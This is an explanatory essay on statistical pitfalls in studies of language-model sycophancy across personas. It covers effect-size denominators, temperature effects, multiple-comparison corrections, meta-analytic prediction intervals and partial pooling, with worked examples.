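| 1 | 10 points | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 18 | 10 points | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 10 points | 0.20 | 1.56 | 1.92 |
| 4,950 | 10 points | 0.20 | 1.98 | 11.1 |

Averaging each persona's replies multiplies d by the square root of the effective number of replies per persona, which depends on the intraclass correlation. Adding prompts can't raise the d for persona averages above 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.00, because the real differences between personas remain in the denominator.

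The paired d in the last column has no such limit. It divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. Each persona is compared with itself on the same prompts, so its general level of sycophancy and the difficulty of its prompts cancel out. Only the residual variation remains, once for each of the two scores being compared, so the standard deviation of the changes is √(2 × 0.45²/k). In practice, some personas would respond more strongly to the new line than others, which would stop d from growing indefinitely. If the personas' true changes had a standard deviation of 4 points, the paired d could not exceed 2.5.

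The d of −4.86 that Yousefi and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Flash is probably a paired d, which divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the paired differences. Dividing their 662-word difference by 4.86 gives 136 words, which is about the standard deviation that their confidence interval implies. The paired d is useful for planning a study, because multiplying it by the square root of the number of pairs gives the t-value. But it measures how consistent a change is, so even a tiny change can have a large paired d.

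Shah and colleagues averaged each persona's replies over 4,950 prompts before calculating d, which removed almost all the reply-level noise from their denominators. For Llama, an 8.1-point difference gave a d of 1.117. If d were calculated from single replies, the same difference would give a value between 0.37 and 0.55, depending on how many replies were partial agreements, which score 0.5. For OLMo, d would fall from 1.282 to between 0.24 and 0.36.

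A d based on persona averages is hard to compare with others, even within the same study. Mistral's d of 0.66 and GPT-OSS's d of −0.60 are both "medium", but the difference is 8.2 points for Mistral and 1.5 for GPT-OSS. The d values are similar in size because the standard deviation of sycophancy rates across personas is 13 points for Mistral and 3 for GPT-OSS. Granite has a smaller difference than SmolLM3 (4.5 points against 5.2) but more than twice the d (1.09 against 0.46).

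Researchers can also raise d by comparing only the most and least agreeable personas, which changes the difference in means as well as the denominator. Suppose agreeableness and sycophancy are bivariate normal with an r of 0.40. Splitting the personas at the median gives a d of 0.67, comparing the top and bottom quarters gives 1.08, and comparing the top and bottom tenths gives 1.51. Testing only extreme groups can be a sensible way to save money, but the resulting d describes the extremes and overstates how much two ordinary personas differ.

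### Replies that barely vary

Language models often give nearly the same answer every time, which can make the denominator of d tiny. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o and three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in place of the participants in 14 psychology studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated published studies with large samples of people. One study tested whether a shopper would travel 20 minutes to save $20 on a cheap item or an expensive one. The researchers collected 1,000 sets of answers for each setup and varied the temperature.

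Twelve effect sizes were above 4.0 in magnitude at the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 or in the original studies was above 2.0. In most of the studies, the effects shrank as the temperature rose.

A difference of one point can produce such values when replies barely vary within each condition. Suppose 995 of 1,000 replies in one condition are "4" and the other five are "5", while in the second condition 995 are "5" and five are "4". The means differ by 0.99 points, and d is 14. If only one reply in each condition differs from the rest, d is 32. If none does, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined.

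Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran 14 Many Labs 2 studies on GPT-3.5. On some questions about politics, economics and morality, the model gave the same answer in all or nearly all runs, as if there were a correct one. They called this the "correct answer" effect, and it prevented them from analysing six of the 14 studies. If both conditions get the same unanimous answer, the difference in means and the standard deviation are both zero, so d is undefined. The model's answer did not change between conditions, but that result can't be expressed in standard deviations. Leaving such studies out of an average d would bias it, because the omitted results are not a random selection.

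Temperature can also change the numerator. When a model chooses between two answers, each probability is raised to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the added line in the invented case raises the chance of agreement on one prompt from 50 to 60 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the 50 percent stays the same and the 60 percent becomes 98 percent, so the difference grows from 10 points to 48. A rise from 60 to 70 percent would shrink to less than 2 points, because both chances would be close to 100 percent.

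In three cases, Saynova and colleagues found that a significant effect in one direction became a significant effect in the other at a different temperature. They had expected temperature to affect only the spread of the answers, and their histograms showed no other shift, but a change in spread alone can't reverse an effect. A d measured at one temperature therefore doesn't reliably predict behaviour at another, even after correcting the denominator.

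Raising the temperature doesn't always make a model's answers more varied. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six models a survey that 598 people in the United States, Mexico and Chile had answered. It asks how strongly a person would express emotions such as pride or guilt in four everyday situations, on a scale from 1 to 6. Each model answered as an American, a Mexican and a Chilean, and the researchers sent each prompt 190 times, treating every repeat as a participant. The spread of the models' answers as Americans was equivalent to choosing evenly among 2.8 of the six ratings, compared with 4.9 for the American participants. The researchers also raised each model's temperature as far as they could without making it incoherent, but this changed the spread significantly in only two of the six models.

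The researchers had planned to repeat the human study's analysis of variance, which tests whether group means differ by more than the variation within groups would produce. Its test statistic, F, divides by the within-group variation. With 190 nearly identical answers in each group, the F values were far higher than in the human study, and every effect was significant. But eta squared, the share of the total variance that an effect accounts for, was very small for all of them.

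These two results are compatible because F and eta squared have different denominators. F compares an effect with the variation among repeats of the same prompt, which was close to zero. Eta squared compares it with all the variation in the data, including the large differences between emotions and situations. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a questionnaire's items vary together across participants, also failed because the 190 "participants" hardly differed.

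Bhattacharyya and colleagues recognised that their repeats were not independent and switched to the Mann-Whitney test. Because it uses ranks, this test is less affected by the lack of variation, but it also assumes independent observations, so 190 repeats still count as 190 participants.

The sample size of 190 doesn't have a firm basis either. The researchers repeatedly drew pairs of samples from one pool of replies and looked for the smallest sample size at which none of the 20 comparisons was significant. But two samples from the same pool differ significantly about 5 percent of the time at any sample size, so the chance that none of the 20 comparisons is significant is about 36 percent whether the samples contain 50 replies or 500.

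Scores near either end of the scale also make d hard to interpret. Because of a ceiling effect in Qwen 3 0.6B, both halves of its personas average 100 percent and the standard deviation is 0.00 to two decimal places, so its published d of −0.06 is a tiny difference divided by a tiny standard deviation. Llama's scores are at the bottom of the scale. Its 8.1-point difference gives a d of about 2.7 when divided by the standard deviation of the less agreeable half (roughly 3 points), but about 0.8 when divided by that of the more agreeable half (roughly 10 points). A d that uses one group's standard deviation is called Glass's delta. The published 1.117 uses the pooled standard deviation, which describes neither half.

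### Why the benchmarks for people do not carry over

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) made the largest comparison of effect sizes in models and people, in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* They repeated 154 experiments from five psychology and management journals with GPT-4 playing the participants, and simulated 1.5 times as many participants as each original experiment had. They converted the effects to r to compare experiments with different outcomes.

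| | Original studies with people | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean r of main effects | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Median r of main effects | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Main effects that were significant | 77% | 86% |

GPT-4 produced a significant effect in the same direction for 76 percent of the main effects that were significant in people. On average, its effects were 1.43 times as large as the originals. The original effect was below GPT-4's 95 percent confidence interval in 51.5 percent of comparisons and above it in 29 percent, so GPT-4 often overstated effects but sometimes understated them. It also produced a significant result for 71.6 percent of the main effects that were not significant in people.

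In a 2025 revision with 156 experiments and three models, Cui and colleagues found that effects in the models were about two to three times as large as in people on Fisher's z scale. Depending on the model, 68 to 83 percent of the originally non-significant effects became significant. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that a separate comparison of 70 survey experiments also found that models overestimate human effects.

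One explanation for GPT-4's larger effects is that simulated participants vary less than real ones. As evidence, Cui and colleagues note that 97 percent of GPT-4's confidence intervals were narrower than the originals. This is weak evidence, because an interval for r calculated with Fisher's method depends only on r and the sample size. GPT-4's samples were 50 percent larger, which would narrow nearly all the intervals even if its answers varied as much as people's. The larger samples also made significant results somewhat more likely. Comparing the raw differences on the original scales would show whether the experiments changed GPT-4's answers more than people's or whether its answers only varied less.

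The size of the inflation also depends on the model. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some people saw a label with an AI system's verdict on each headline. The paper reports the label's effect as partial eta squared, the share of variance the label accounts for after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. For two groups of equal size, partial eta squared converts approximately to d = 2√(η² / (1 − η²)).

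| Who rated the headlines | Partial eta squared | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.002 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.168 | 0.90 |

By the usual labels, the effect is negligible in people and large in the smallest model. Partial eta squared would be high whether the AI verdict strongly affected Llama's ratings or those ratings varied little for other reasons. The second explanation is plausible because Llama rated headlines that favoured the other side practically the same as neutral ones, whereas people rated them 1.2 points lower.

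Cohen's labels of small, medium and large assume the variation usually found among people. In a study of language models, the denominator may instead contain sampling noise, differences between prompts or differences between personas the researchers invented. The label can therefore depend on the number of prompts. In the hypothetical example, the same ten-point rise is small over single replies (0.20), nearly large with 18 prompts per persona (0.79) and very large with 150 (1.56). Lin advises giving less weight to the size of any single effect and more to whether the pattern holds when researchers change prompts and settings.

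### Which standard deviation to use

Each candidate standardiser suits a different question. The table applies each one to the rise from 50 to 60 percent. The only new assumption is the 15-point figure for people.

| Standardiser | SD in points | d | What d compares the rise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 49.5 | 0.20 | The variation a user meets from one reply to the next |
| Observed persona averages, 18 prompts | 12.6 | 0.79 | A mixture of real persona differences and noise |
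| True persona rates | 5 | 2.00 | Real differences between the personas |
| People answering the same prompts | 15 | 0.67 | Differences between people |
| All variance components | 49.5 | 0.20 | All the variation in the design |

Researchers interested in personas should use the standard deviation of the personas' true rates, which does not depend on the number of prompts. They can estimate it directly with a mixed model or subtract the noise variance by hand. With 18 prompts, the persona averages have a variance of 0.0160, of which 0.2425 / 18 = 0.0135 is noise. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0025, so the estimated standard deviation is 0.05. The subtraction becomes unreliable when noise makes up most of the variance, and can leave a negative number.

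The human standard deviation is the right choice for a claim such as "this system prompt changes the model by as much as people differ from one another". Calculating it requires people to answer the same prompts as the model under the same scoring rules, and persona studies rarely collect such data. A standard deviation from a published study of people that used other questions and another scale would not support the claim.

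The psychologists Jacob Westfall, David Kenny and Charles Judd proposed the last option in 2014 for experiments in which a sample of participants responds to a sample of stimuli, such as words or faces. Their d divides the difference by the square root of the sum of all the variance components:

d = difference in means / √( V(persona) + V(prompt) + V(effect by persona) + V(effect by prompt) + V(residual) )

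V stands for variance, and personas take the place of participants here. The third and fourth components measure how much the effect varies across personas and across prompts, and both are zero in the invented case. The residual has to describe single replies, because averaging ten samples of each reply before fitting the model would make the residual too small and d too large.

In the invented case, this d matches the d for single replies because the components add up to the total variance of a reply. Its advantage is that paired and unpaired studies, or a study with 18 prompts and one with 150, should give the same value apart from sampling error. It still depends on the temperature and on how varied the personas and prompts are.

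There is a good case for reporting only raw differences in sycophancy rates, without d, since readers understand ten percentage points without help. Even so, a ten-point rise on prompts that invite flattery may not be comparable with a ten-point rise on prompts that discourage it. Standardising is more useful when studies use different scales. If one study measures the percentage of replies that side with the user, a second uses a judge model's ratings from 1 to 5 and a third counts words of praise, their raw differences lack the common unit needed for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Standardising also helps with a single unfamiliar scale, as few readers know whether 0.3 points on a judge's rating is a lot.

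Standardised effects are comparable across studies if the standard deviations describe the same kind of variation. This requires the same definition of the standardiser, a similar range of personas and prompts, similar temperature settings, and scores that aren't bunched at one end of the scale. Otherwise, a meta-analysis can show differences that do not exist. Two teams might run the invented case, one with 18 prompts per persona and the other with 150, and report d values of 0.79 and 1.56 for identical behaviour. If both also published the standard deviation of single replies, a meta-analyst could convert both results to 0.20.

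Shah and colleagues compare their average d of 0.757 with values of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 that they attribute to research on reducing sycophancy with synthetic training data, and conclude that personality has a strong influence. However, the denominator of their d is the standard deviation of persona averages over 4,950 prompts, which can't be calculated in a study without personas. The d values therefore can't show which influence is stronger, but comparing both effects in percentage points on the same prompts could.

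### Measures for yes-or-no outcomes

When each reply either sides with the user or doesn't, several measures don't use the standard deviation. The simplest is the risk difference, one percentage minus the other. In the invented case it is 10 percentage points, or ten more sycophantic replies in every hundred. The risk difference doesn't change with the number of prompts per persona.

The odds ratio compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Here it is (0.60 / 0.40) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 1.5. Near 0 or 100 percent, it can differ greatly between models with the same risk difference. For Mistral, sycophancy was 24.6 percent in the less agreeable half and 32.8 percent in the more agreeable half. For Llama, it was 1.0 and 9.1 percent. The risk differences are 8.2 points for Mistral and 8.1 for Llama, but the odds ratios are about 1.5 and 9.9 (approximate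 because partial agreements count as half). The odds ratio reflects that sycophancy became nine times as common in Llama, while the risk difference reflects how many extra sycophantic replies a user would notice. Readers need the percentages for both halves to see both effects.

The odds ratio also depends on averaging, though less obviously. Suppose the model agrees 10 percent of the time on half of the prompts and 90 percent of the time on the other half, for an average of 50 percent. If the added line raises these rates to 23.7 and 96.2 percent, the average rises to 60 percent. The odds ratio is about 2.8 on every prompt, but 1.5 when calculated from the averages. A mixed model for yes-or-no data estimates the 2.8 and a simple table of totals gives the 1.5, so readers need to know which kind of odds ratio a paper reports.

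Cliff's delta is the chance that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. For single yes-or-no replies it equals the risk difference: (0.60 × 0.50) − (0.40 × 0.50) = 0.10. It suits ratings from 1 to 5 because it uses only their order. It is still defined when replies are unanimous, and is 0 if both conditions get the same answer. If every reply in one condition is higher, it is 1, whether the answers moved from 4 to 5 or from 1 to 5. Averaging also inflates it, from 0.10 over single replies to 0.42 with 18 prompts and 0.73 with 150 when persona averages are normally distributed.

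### The d of 2.33

SmolLM3's d is 0.46 in the tables of Shah and colleagues but 2.33 in their abstract and introduction. The published numbers don't support a different denominator as the explanation. SmolLM3's two halves differ by 5.2 points, so a d of 2.33 would require a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The standard deviation is 12 points across all personas and 11 to 12 within each half.

Extreme groups are an unlikely explanation. Based on the researchers' fitted line for SmolLM3, the two groups would have to be almost five standard deviations apart in agreeableness. That would mean comparing only about five of the most agreeable personas with about five of the least agreeable.

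One other comparison gives a value close to 2.33. SmolLM3's sycophancy rate was 41 percent without a persona and 14.6 percent with the less agreeable half of the personas. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation within that half gives about 2.3. But this would measure how much disagreeable personas reduce sycophancy, which is not how the abstract describes the effect. With 13 models and many possible comparisons, one could easily fall near 2.33 by chance.

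The paper does not show where 2.33 comes from, and the number may be left over from an earlier set of results. Two other statements in the paper don't match its tables. The caption of a chart comparing all 13 models describes Qwen 2.5 as notably more susceptible than Granite, but the tables give Qwen a d of 0.56 and Granite 1.09. The text puts the average d of the nine significant models at 0.757, but the nine values in the table average 0.80. Shah and colleagues say the raw test results are online, so someone may be able to trace the 2.33. Until then, anyone citing the study's largest effect should use OLMo's 1.282, along with the 5.8-point difference behind it.

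## Testing the same effect in many models

OLMo's d of 1.282 and Llama's r of 0.868 are each the largest of 13 results. Testing more models makes it more likely that at least one gives a significant result by chance, and it tends to raise the largest result. If agreeableness had no effect in any model, each test at the 0.05 level would still have a 5 percent chance of a false positive, and 13 independent tests would have about a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of producing at least one.

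Tests on models that answer the same prompts are not independent. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19 percent of the 2,000 simulated studies, compared with 26 percent for six independent tests. Dependence doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 for 13 tests, but it concentrates them in fewer studies, which tend to have several each. Significant results for three models in one study are therefore weaker evidence than significant results from three separate studies.

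### Three corrections on 13 p-values

Suppose tests of 13 models give six p-values below 0.05 (0.001, 0.004, 0.011, 0.019, 0.030 and 0.042) and seven above it. Without correction, the first six results are significant at the 0.05 level. The table shows the threshold each p-value has to meet under three common corrections.

| Rank | p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
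| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0038 | 0.0042 | 0.0077 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0038 | 0.0045 | 0.0115 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0038 | 0.0050 | 0.0154 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0038 | 0.0056 | 0.0192 |
| 6 | 0.042 | 0.0038 | 0.0063 | 0.0231 |
| Models that pass | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0038. Only the first model passes, and the second misses narrowly.

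Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/13. If it passes, the second smallest is compared with 0.05/12, the third with 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. Here the second smallest, 0.004, is below 0.0042, but the third, 0.011, is above 0.0045, so the effect is significant in only two models.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method sets a threshold for each p-value by multiplying 0.05/13 by its rank. The researcher finds the last p-value in the table that meets its threshold and counts that result and all those above it as significant. The third p-value, 0.011, is just below its threshold of 0.0115 and no later one passes, so three models count as significant. Some papers report adjusted p-values instead. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula: each p-value times the number of tests, divided by its rank, or the result from a later rank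 if that is smaller. The third model's adjusted value is 0.011 × 13/3 = 0.048, and the fourth's is 0.062.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of any false positive in the set, to 5 percent, however the tests depend on each other. Holm always finds at least as many significant results as Bonferroni, so the main reasons to use Bonferroni are that it is simple and extends easily to confidence intervals. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With a 5 percent limit, about one in 20 significant results may be false. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence.

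### Which tests belong to the family

All three corrections depend on the number of tests in the family, meaning the set of tests over which the researcher wants to control the error rate. Which tests belong in the family depends on the claim the researcher is making.

| Claim | Family | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, the one model named in advance, shows the effect | 1 test | None |
| Every model on this list shows the effect | 13 tests, one per model | Holm |
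| Most models on this list deserve a follow-up study | 13 tests, one per model | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Llama is more affected than OLMo, OLMo more than Granite, and so on | 78 tests, one per pair | Holm |
| Small models in general show the effect | No set of separate tests | Mean and prediction interval |

Rankings require correction for the largest families of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models on a test of general knowledge and highlights the eight pairs that are adjacent in the ranking. It applies Holm's procedure to all 36 possible pairs because the ranking implies a comparison between every two models. After this correction, the models in three of the eight adjacent pairs are statistically indistinguishable.

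Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. One of those three missed the threshold in a second, equally defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033. A result this close to the threshold is too fragile to support a ranking.

Researchers can also split a large set of tests into several families. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) examines whether asking a chatbot for one style, such as a professional tone, changes another, such as friendliness. It divides 2,496 tests into 16 families of 156. Before correction, 1,798 tests were significant, compared with 1,400 under Holm and 1,347 under Bonferroni. One p-value for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.0025 to 0.39. The paper notes that failing a strict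 correction is not evidence that an effect is absent.

A study that corrects for only some of its multiple tests must limit its claims accordingly. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, corrects for the number of words tested within each comparison but not across its nine subject areas, its models and its measures. It therefore describes patterns across subject areas without claiming that they are statistically significant.

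No formula determines the family, so researchers have to define it before they see the p-values. In the example above, the model with a p-value of 0.004 fails Bonferroni in a family of 13 but passes in a family of 12. Someone could make it pass by deciding afterwards to exclude a model at the ceiling. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by declaring two families in advance, one for neighbours in a ranking and one for all pairs.

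Lin recommends naming one or a few main tests in advance and applying the Holm correction to them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits a limited set of exploratory tests. For an open-ended search, Lin advises reporting estimates and confidence intervals without claiming significance.

Correcting for multiple tests also raises the number of personas a study needs. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with 80 percent power takes 194 personas for a single two-sided test, but 342 under a Bonferroni correction for 13 models.

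### What correction cannot repair

A correction for multiple tests assumes that each p-value is valid. With 275 independent personas, a correlation of about 0.17 is still significant after a Bonferroni correction for 13 two-sided tests. If the personas overlap so much that they amount to only 30 independent ones, the correlation has to reach about 0.51.

Twelve of the 13 correlations that Shah and colleagues report, nine positive and three negative, exceed 0.17 in size. With 30 effective personas, only six of the nine positive correlations would pass. The number of independent personas therefore matters much more than correcting for 13 models.

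Correcting for multiple tests also doesn't reveal whether a correlation comes from a few extreme personas. In the hypothetical study with 30 villains, the r of 0.71 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a billion tests, even though agreeableness and sycophancy are unrelated within each group.

Testing an effect in many models also doesn't remove errors in the scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found in simulations that statistical tests on a judge model's raw scores produce too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which people score a small sample of the replies and the researcher uses their scores to estimate and correct the judge's bias.

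In Shah and colleagues' study, multiple testing is a less serious concern than what the 275 personas represent and whether the two scores share a source. If no model had an effect and the 13 tests were independent, the chance of nine or more false positives would be about one in a billion. The real chance is higher because the models share personas and prompts. But the largest p-value among the nine positive correlations is 0.0002, which is still only 0.0026 after multiplying by 13 to correct for the number of tests.

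### Why counting significant models misleads

Shah and colleagues' headline result is that nine of 13 models show the effect. Statisticians call this kind of summary vote counting. One problem is that the count depends on the amount of data as well as on the effect. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 in all 13 models. With 275 independent personas, nearly every two-sided test would be significant, and the count would be 13 of 13. With 30 personas, each test would have a 36 percent chance of being significant, and the count would average about five. Readers would probably conclude that most models don't show the effect, although all of them do.

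A count also hides the differences between the other four models. It puts GPT-OSS 20B in the same category as a model with no correlation, although its r of −0.475 gives a t of about −8.9. That is stronger evidence than there is for the positive correlations in SmolLM3, Qwen 2.5 and MiniCPM4. Qwen 3 0.6B has no meaningful r because of its ceiling effect. "Nine positive, three negative and one not measurable" would be more accurate, but it still omits the sizes of the correlations.

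### A mean and a prediction interval

A random-effects meta-analysis estimates the average effect and its heterogeneity, which is how much the effect varies between models beyond sampling error. The calculation for the 12 models with a measurable correlation takes five steps.

1. Convert each r to Fisher's z. Llama's 0.868 becomes 1.32 and GPT-OSS's −0.475 becomes −0.52. Each z has a sampling variance of 1/(275 − 3) = 0.0037.
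2. Average the 12 values. All have the same sampling variance, so they get equal weight. The mean is 0.500, which converts back to an r of 0.46.
3. Estimate the variance between models. The 12 values have a variance of 0.370. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves 0.367, which meta-analysts call τ² (tau squared). Its square root, τ, is 0.61.
4. Calculate the standard error of the mean, √(0.370/12) = 0.176. With the t-value for 12 models, 2.20, the 95 percent interval for the mean is 0.11 to 0.89 in z, or 0.11 to 0.71 in r.
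5. Calculate the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new model is expected to fall:

mean ± t × √( τ² + SE² ) = 0.500 ± 2.23 × √( 0.367 + 0.031 ) = 0.500 ± 1.405

This converts to an r between −0.72 and 0.96. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter proposed the formula for collections of medical studies in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009). The t-value has two fewer degrees of freedom than the number of models. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this as an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in τ².

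The same approach works for the percentage-point difference between the more and less agreeable halves. Those differences have unequal standard errors, so the second column below uses an unweighted average.

| Summary of 12 models | r | High minus low (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.46 | 3.8 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.11 to 0.71 | 1.2 to 6.4 |
| 95% prediction interval | −0.72 to 0.96 | −5 to 13 |

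The average correlation is probably positive, but the next small model's correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to almost perfect. Under the assumptions of the calculation, there is roughly a 78 percent chance that it is positive. Including Qwen 3 0.6B, with its published r of 0.005, would lower the mean to 0.43 and hardly change the prediction interval.

Real differences between models account for about 99 percent of the variance in the 12 values of z, so testing more personas would not narrow the prediction interval. Even if the 275 personas amounted to only 30 independent ones, the interval would be −0.69 to 0.95. Testing more models would help estimate the mean and τ more precisely, but if the models really differ this much, the interval will stay wide.

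Higgins and colleagues show why the mean is not enough. They compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which showed no heterogeneity, with 80 invented studies whose effects varied widely. Both data sets had the same mean and standard error, but a doctor could expect a similar effect everywhere only if the results looked like the real trials. If they looked like the invented studies, the effect would depend heavily on the setting.

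### What the prediction interval assumes

The calculation treats the models as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results we have no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another. This is a judgement, since nobody drew the 12 models at random from a list of all small models. Higgins and colleagues stress that random-effects analysis does not require the studies to be a random sample. But the interval applies only to a new model similar to the ones tested, so it would be a poor guide to a much larger commercial model.

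It also assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution on Fisher's scale. Twelve values are too few to check this. If small models fall into two types, one with positive correlations and one with negative correlations, a single normal distribution doesn't describe either type.

Prediction intervals are also less reliable when few models are tested. A 95 percent prediction interval is supposed to cover 95 percent of true effects on average over many meta-analyses. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated collections of three to 100 studies and found that, with few studies, many intervals cover nearly all true effects while others cover far fewer. The interval from −0.72 to 0.96 may therefore cover the true effects in more or fewer than 95 percent of small models.

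The models were also all tested on the same 275 personas. If those personas happen to give unusually high correlations, they may do so in every model. This error shifts the mean without adding to the differences between models, so the standard error in step 4 does not include it. The effect is small if the 275 personas are independent. Even if the sampling errors were identical in every model, the standard error would rise only from 0.176 to 0.186. If the personas were equivalent to only 30 independent ones, it could reach 0.26, and the interval for the mean correlation would then include zero (−0.07 to 0.79). Models that share ancestry or training data are also not independent of each other, so 12 related models provide less information than 12 unrelated ones.

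Some of the variation in r between models may come from the measurement, since some models, such as SmolLM3, may have a lower r only because their agreeableness ratings vary so little.

### The best of 13

Suppose that a study tests 13 models with 30 effective personas, and that every model has a true r of 0.50. On Fisher's z scale, the true value is 0.55 and the standard error is 0.19. The highest of 13 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest z will be about 0.55 + 1.67 × 0.19 = 0.87, which converts to an r of 0.70. The lowest r will be about 0.22. A paper might call the first model highly susceptible and the second resistant, although both have the same true r. With 275 independent personas, the highest r would be about 0.57.

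*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) describes large estimates as a by-product of large standard errors. Significance thresholds make the exaggeration worse. With 30 effective personas and a Bonferroni correction for 13 models, only correlations of at least 0.51 count as significant. If the true correlation is 0.30, every significant positive estimate will be at least 0.21 too high.

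The simplest remedy is to retest the model with the largest effect on new personas and prompts, and to report the second result as the estimate, because only the first was selected for being large.

### Partial pooling instead of correction

Gelman and colleagues argue that researchers should usually replace corrections for multiple comparisons with a multilevel model. They doubt that an effect is ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting an effect's direction wrong or greatly overstating its size. A standard correction doesn't directly address either error, because it widens the intervals without changing the estimates.

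A multilevel model moves the estimates towards each other, which statisticians call partial pooling or shrinkage. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. Tested separately, seven sites had a significant effect. Five remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, and six after a procedure that controls the false discovery rate. The multilevel model pulled each site's estimate towards the overall average, and pulled less certain estimates more strongly.

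When all the sampling errors are equal, the calculation is simple. Each estimate moves towards the mean by the fraction

sampling variance / (sampling variance + τ²)

If all 13 models have the same true correlation, τ² will be close to zero and the fraction close to 1. The best model's r of 0.70 then shrinks almost to 0.50, which is correct. In Shah and colleagues' data, the fraction is 0.0037/0.370, or 1 percent, so Llama's r falls only from 0.868 to 0.866. With 30 effective personas, it would fall to 0.85. Picking the best of 13 similar models therefore doesn't by itself explain Llama's high correlation, but extreme personas or a shared source still could.

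Partial pooling is well suited to estimating effects across many models. However, it can pull the estimate for a truly exceptional model too close to the others, and the estimate of τ² is unreliable when there are few models. A researcher who only wants to establish that one of a few named models shows an effect can use the Holm correction without assuming anything about how effects are distributed.

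A multilevel model doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret general claims, applies no correction, partly because its multilevel models include random effects for participants and for the scientific conclusions they read. These random effects shrink the estimates for individual participants and conclusions, but they don't shrink the main comparisons towards each other, whereas Gelman and colleagues' model shrinks the estimates for the eight sites towards each other. To get that shrinkage in a persona study, the analysis has to let the effect of agreeableness itself vary by language model.

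Pooling also cannot make up for missing data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) combines results from nine benchmarks for AI agents, in which different AI models ran with different supporting software. It warns that a hierarchical statistical model will still produce estimates for comparisons that the data hardly support. If two sets of AI models have no benchmark or software in common, the comparison between them rests on the statistical model's assumptions.

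### Choices of prompt, judge and scoring rule

Partial pooling can only use the results that researchers include in the analysis. Suppose a team tries three wordings of the prompt, two judge models and three scoring rules on each of 13 models. That makes 18 versions per model and 234 results. If the true r is 0.50 everywhere and there are 30 effective personas, the highest of 234 independent results would average about 0.80. The versions share personas and many replies, so the actual average would be between 0.70 and 0.80. If the paper reports only the highest result, readers won't know about the other 233.

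In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) lists this among the main threats to research on language models, because generating another set of replies costs so little. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* generates 252 versions of one simulated survey sample to study such choices.

A specification curve shows how a researcher's choices affect a result. The researcher lists every defensible option for each choice, calculates the effect for all combinations (or a random sample of them), and plots the results from lowest to highest. Researchers first used the method to examine choices in data analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents produced 4,392 analyses of a single data set on immigration and welfare, all of which passed a methodological review.

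In 2026, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to prompts in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*. They used language models as simulated respondents to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples. The full grid had 2,592 cells and covered six models, with 600 specifications.

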